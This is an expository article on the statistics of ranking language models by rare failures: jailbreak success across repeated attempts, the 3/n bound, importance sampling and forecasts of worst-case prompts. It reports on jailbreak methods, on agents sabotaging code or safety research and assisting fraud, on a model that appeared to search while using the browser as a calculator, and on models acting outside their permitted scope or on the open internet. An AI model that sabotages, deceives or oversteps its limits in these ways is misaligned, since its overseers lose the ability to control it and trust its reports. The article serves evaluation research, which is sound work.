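Few reversals between tested models are documented, and developers have published little of the data that would reveal them. VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures about three models, all since replaced. Anthropic gave attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 after up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google published no such figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

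The results of Feng and colleagues imply one reversal that they don't point out. The next table gives the one-attempt rate calculated from their fitted a and b, and the measured rate after 1,000 attempts.

| Attack method, judge | One attempt, GPT-4.1-mini / Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 attempts, GPT-4.1-mini / Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BoN, HarmBench classifier | 15% / 5% | 92.6% / 97.6% |
| BoN, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 13% / 3% | 88.6% / 88.0% |
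| Jailbreak-R1, HarmBench classifier | 20% / 10% | 100.0% / 98.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 15% / 6% | 98.4% / 92.7% |
| ADV-LLM, HarmBench classifier | 27% / 68% | 75.2% / 100.0% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 23% / 57% | 72.2% / 99.3% |

When the HarmBench classifier scores BoN attacks, a single attempt is about three times as likely to succeed against GPT-4.1-mini as against Llama, but after 1,000 attempts the attack has succeeded on more requests against Llama. The fitted value of a is 0.37 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.81 for Llama, and the fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts. GPT-4.1-mini apparently has more requests on which the attack succeeds easily and also more on which it hardly ever succeeds.

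The final gap is only about eight requests, and it depends on the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the models are almost level after 1,000 attempts, and the fitted exponents suggest that Llama would overtake soon after. The attack method matters more than the number of attempts. ADV-LLM makes Llama look far less safe from the first attempt, probably because its developers trained it on a related Llama model, while Jailbreak-R1 makes GPT-4.1-mini look less safe throughout.

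Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, provide a larger set of tested models. Their benchmark gives coding agents software tasks with a built-in risk, such as an instruction to send confidential data to an outside server, and checks whether the agent causes actual harm. They ran each task four times with 11 models and applied the unbiased estimator with n = 4. Of the 55 pairs of models, only one changed order between one run and four:

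| | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in none of four runs | 32.6% | 26.2% |
| Harm in one to three runs | 15.2% | 29.7% |
| Harm in all four runs | 52.1% | 44.1% |
| One-run rate | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Four-run rate | 67.4% | 73.8% |

GPT-5.5 has more tasks that always end in harm and more that never do, while Qwen3.7-Max has more that sometimes do. A reversal requires this crossing. The one-run rates are practically tied, since their 0.9-point gap is about as large as the variation between runs. The models were also scored on different sets of tasks and software tools, which could explain part of the four-run gap.

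In this test, 54 of 55 pairs of models kept their order between one run and four, which suggests that models with fewer harmful outcomes on one run usually had fewer over several. Four runs are few, though, and more runs might change the order of other pairs. Qwen3.8-Max had a lower harm rate than Claude Opus 4.8 after one run, at 16.6% against 19.1%, but after four runs the rates were almost equal, at 25.0% and 25.4%.

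Attacks on image models are a related example, but they are limited by the number of optimization steps, not the number of independent attempts. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studied 42 image encoders, which convert images into numbers for other models to use. Seventeen of them lost at least 20 points in the deeper evaluation. When the researchers could test only 11 encoders in depth, choosing them by survival rate found five of the 17, while choosing them by a measure of how quickly an attack weakens them found 11.

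Changing the attack method can reverse the ranking of two language models even when the number of attempts stays the same. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training, allowing ten queries per request. The extra training lowered the success rate of the PAIR attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of the GCG attack from 36% to 67%. He and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against Llama 3.1 8B than against GPT-4o under nine of the 11 methods, equally often under one, and less often under the other (84.5% compared with 96.0%). As *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a curve of success against attempts describes the attack and the judge as well as the tested model.

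A large N can also hide differences between models. After ten queries with PAIR, the success rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5 were 99%, 97% and 97%, so the test could hardly rank them. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore also measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half the requests. The largest model (7 billion parameters) required 2.5 times as much as the smallest (0.5 billion). Part of that difference arises because a larger model takes more computation to run, so it overstates how much harder the larger model is to attack per query.

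## Rare failures in a random sample

Some failures matter even if a model almost never produces them. Suppose model A fails on one prompt in 100,000 and model B on one in 10,000. On 1,000 random prompts, A has no failures 99% of the time and B has none 90% of the time, so about nine tests in ten end in a tie at zero. Larger samples give these results, if the two models' failures are unrelated:

| Random prompts | B fails more often (correct) | Tie | A fails more often (wrong) |
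|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 37% | 4% |
| 37,000 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The third row shows the sample size that the formula for ordinary test questions gives for a 95% chance of ranking A and B correctly, counting a tie as half correct. B fails ten times as often as A, but their failure rates differ by only 0.009 percentage points, and detecting so small a difference takes a large sample.

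### What a clean test shows

If a model fails each independent prompt with probability p, it passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is nearly 3. So 3/n is an upper 95% bound on the failure rate after n prompts without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided n is above 30. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, which is 30 times B's true rate and 300 times A's.

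The 3 in the 3/n bound depends on how certain the evaluator wants to be. A statistics note from the University of York allows a 2.5% chance of a clean test instead of 5%, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 99% intervals, which raise it to 5.3/n, or 5.3 failures per million after a million clean runs.

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 prompts takes about 300,000 prompts without a failure. A model that fails at exactly that rate would pass this test only 5% of the time. A model would have an even chance of passing if it failed about once in 430,000 prompts.

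These bounds can't be used to rank models tested on different numbers of prompts. A model with no failures in 10,000 prompts gets a bound of 0.03%, but the same model with no failures in 1,000 prompts gets 0.3%.

The bound also assumes independent prompts from the target distribution. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists reasons why reliability claims are harder to make for language models than for coin tosses, including the need to define intended use and the dependence between interactions. If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 paraphrases of each of ten requests, and a model treats all paraphrases of a request alike, the test has only ten independent trials and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 26%.

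### The average and the worst prompt

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one response to it shows the failure. The average failure rate is the mean of these probabilities over the target distribution. If one failure would be a disaster, a developer may care more about the chance of at least one failure in n uses than about the average. A developer may also care more about the largest elicitation probability among n prompts, which shows whether somebody is likely to come across a prompt that makes the model fail reliably.

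If every use brings a fresh random prompt, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − average rate)^n. For every n, this gives the same ranking of models as the average rate. The largest elicitation probability can give a different ranking. Suppose A has an elicitation probability of 0.00001 on every prompt, while B always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Their average rates are the same as before, 0.00001 for A and 0.0001 for B.

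| Prompts | Chance of any failure, A / B | Typical largest elicitation probability, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% / 1% | 0.00001 / 0 |
| 1,000 | 1% / 10% | 0.00001 / 0 |
| 10,000 | 10% / 63% | 0.00001 / 1 |
| 100,000 | 63% / almost 100% | 0.00001 / 1 |

(The typical value is the median over random sets of prompts.) Judged by their worst prompts, B looks safer than A in samples of up to about 7,000 prompts and far more dangerous in larger ones. This ranking can change only because neither model dominates the other.

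The ranking of models by their chance of failing at least once can also change if people send the same prompt repeatedly, as attackers do. Real use is probably a mix of new and repeated prompts.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the largest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of prompts from a test of 100 to 1,000. Their method has four steps:

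1. Draw m prompts from the distribution the model will face and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of all m prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n. The line gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back into a probability.

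The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the share of cases above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so in this method each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor.

For example, suppose the top 1% of model X's prompts start at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% start at 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is 10^(−2.25), or 0.0056. Model Y has higher values in the small test but a flatter line:

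| Prompts | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.0056 | 0.0024 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.020 | 0.004 |

X looks safer than Y when we compare the worst prompts in the test, but Y is forecast to be safer in a larger deployment. That forecast depends on two slopes, and the real method fits each one to only ten prompts.

The first step takes a lot of computation if the evaluator has to sample many responses per prompt, and it tends to overstate the worst cases. If 1,000 prompts all have an elicitation probability of 0.1% and each gets 100 responses, at least one prompt will almost certainly show two or more failures by chance. The largest estimate will then be at least 2%, 20 times the true value. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer. This takes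 a single pass through the model but leaves out every other wording of that answer.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous information, with four models and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast of the largest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

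Errors of this size would not affect a ranking if they were the same on both sides of the comparison. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared two generators of attack prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. A red team with a fixed budget could buy 10 to 100 times as many prompts from Haiku. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts from each generator to forecast which one would produce the prompt with the highest elicitation probability within the budget.

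The forecast chose correctly in 63% of 223 combinations of test size, budget and price, a small improvement on the 54% from always picking the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. The 223 combinations are not independent tests because they reuse prompts from the same two generators. In one case, Sonnet's worst prompts were more effective than Haiku's when both models generated the same number of prompts, and the gap widened as that number grew. However, ten times as many prompts from Haiku still produced the better attack.

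The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption, as do users who find new uses for it. The forecasts also depend heavily on which prompts are in the test. In the worst case, Model B, 90% of 1,000-prompt tests give an elicitation probability of zero for every prompt, so there is no line to fit. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the models themselves so that forecasts of their most extreme risks become more accurate.

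### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling draws more of the kinds of prompts on which failures are common, then corrects for the oversampling. If a prompt has probability P under the target distribution and the evaluator draws it with probability Q, each failure on it counts as P/Q instead of 1. The average is unbiased as long as the evaluator can draw every prompt on which the model might fail.

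Suppose prompts that contain a table make up 1% of use, and a model fails on 1% of those and on nothing else. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary prompts would produce one failure on average. If half the test prompts contain tables, 10,000 prompts would produce about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, which is still 1 in 10,000 but as precise as an estimate from 500,000 ordinary prompts.

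The saving depends on knowing where the model fails. One failure on a prompt without a table would have a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and triple the estimate. The same test would give a much noisier estimate for a second model that fails mostly on such prompts. Evaluators may therefore need a different Q for each model, but P has to stay the same, or they would be comparing failure rates for different uses.

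Kim and colleagues used a program to find a suitable Q for each model. Their inputs came from templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. The program starts with uniform draws, shifts towards the values that occur in failures and repeats this ten times. The final Q still includes some uniform draws so that no weight becomes too large. Failures were often very concentrated. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

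On another template, a majority vote of 16 answers was wrong at these rates:

| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b-low | 0.0254% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.0328% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.0614% |

All three models are more than 99.9% accurate, so an ordinary benchmark would hardly separate them. Under the formula for random samples, it takes about 18,000 problems to order the first and last with 95% certainty, and about 290,000 to order the first two. On this template, importance sampling reduced the runs needed for equally precise estimates by a factor of about 4 to 16. The largest reduction on any template was 156-fold, but there was almost none where failures were spread out.

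*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to responses instead of prompts. The method alters a model's internal activations to make it comply with harmful requests more often, samples responses from this unsafe version, and weights each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The results matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but the method requires access to the model's weights. It also provides the elicitation probabilities used in the first step of Jones and colleagues' method, without limiting them to one specific answer.

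The new estimates show how much a worst-prompt ranking can depend on wording. Ordinary paraphrases of 309 harmful requests often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the chance that at least one of n others would exceed a threshold τ, which is

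1 − (share of prompts at or below τ)^n.

The predictions were reliable, but nearly every request must have had paraphrases in both groups, so the experiment says little about new requests.

Some methods estimate the probability of a failure by extrapolating from a model's internal activations, so they don't need to observe one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared two such methods against importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It notes that one of the two methods can be biased because it combines two parts of the activations as if they were independent. This bias, like the bias from sampled negatives, could reverse the order of two models.

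### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A related method breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a model writes 20,000 tokens or more in a response. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses. They then varied these to get 900 more prompts whose responses were at least as long as the shortest of the 100, and repeated the process. Each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, so it multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.5% of the prompts after three stages had responses of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

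These two models would have been easy to rank without the staged method. In 1,000 plain prompts, GPT-5.4 would fail about 13 times and Sonnet usually not at all. The staged method adds an estimate of how rare Sonnet's failures are. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the models ran at different reasoning settings and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet. Among the prompts that passed the filter, Sonnet's failure rate would be about 0.12%, still about a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

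The prompts were random strings of tokens, chosen with the help of a small language model. Using a different small model lowered the estimated rate of repetitive responses from Qwen3.8-27B by a factor of 56. Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning still ranked in the same order under both sets of prompts, with Qwen more prone to very long responses and Nemotron more prone to repetition. Eshra and colleagues present their results as comparisons under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see these failures.

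### Searching for failures

Deliberate search does not estimate the probability of failure, but it can find failures that no random sample of practical size would contain, so developers can fix them before release. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports case studies of AI agents sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or miss common ones because it covers the wrong inputs.

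Search results can rank models only if the same effort goes into searching each one. Suppose model A fails on 1 in 100,000 random prompts and model B on 1 in 10,000. A red team that tries 100,000 random prompts on A and 1,000 on B has a 63% chance of finding a failure in A and a 10% chance of finding one in B, although B is the less reliable model. A better search method would change these probabilities, but unequal effort could still reverse the ranking.

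Testing two models on the same number of prompts doesn't make the comparison fair if the prompts came from a search for one model's failures. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer builds a test from prompts on which the old model failed, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to score lower. Another test in the card comes closer to equal effort against each model. Attackers adapt to each model's answers, and OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all n attempts, for different values of n.

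Some tests start an episode in a state that the model might rarely reach by itself. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, gave four Claude models ordinary opportunities for sabotage, and also placed them in the middle of tasks where sabotage had already begun. The second test measures how often a model continues sabotage, but the overall risk also depends on how often it starts. If model A starts sabotage once in a million tasks and continues half the time, while model B starts once in 1,000 tasks and continues 5% of the time, A looks ten times worse in the second test but completes sabotage a hundredth as often.

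### Large samples of real tasks

Random samples of real use have done better than collections of difficult prompts at predicting which of two successive models misbehaves more often. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next response, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They later compared these predictions with real use. Among categories that also had a test of difficult prompts, and where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the sampled conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly only 54% of the time. In a similar comparison, predictions based on public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent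 conversations were right 63.9% of the time.

The method depends on reproducing the conditions of use. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2. The error arose mainly because the simulation did not match the real system closely enough. Sample size also limits the method. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

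OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a similar simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags fall on unrelated tasks, a halving becomes statistically significant at about 12 flags against 24. In 54,000 tasks, that is one flag per 4,500 tasks for the better model and one per 2,250 for the other. For much rarer misbehaviour, a test of this size could not reliably distinguish a halving from no change. OpenAI later clarified that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

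Outside evaluators often have far fewer episodes. IT Brief UK reported in August 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 19 actions came from ten runs, so they are not 19 independent failures. If each model had about 17 runs, the test is good evidence that Mythos 5 overstepped more often in this setting than the five models that stayed within scope. The test can't rank those five, because each could still have a failure rate of up to about 16%. The institute drew a narrower conclusion, that the behaviour in the most serious case was "possible, sustained, and new".

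An average over a very large number of episodes can still mislead if the failures share a cause. After four incidents in which Claude acted on the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for others and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. The review found the same four and no others as severe. All four came from one partner's tests, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a configuration error had connected it. The low rate therefore mainly reflects how rare that error was. To compare how two models behave after such an error, an evaluator would have to reproduce it safely and test both models many times.
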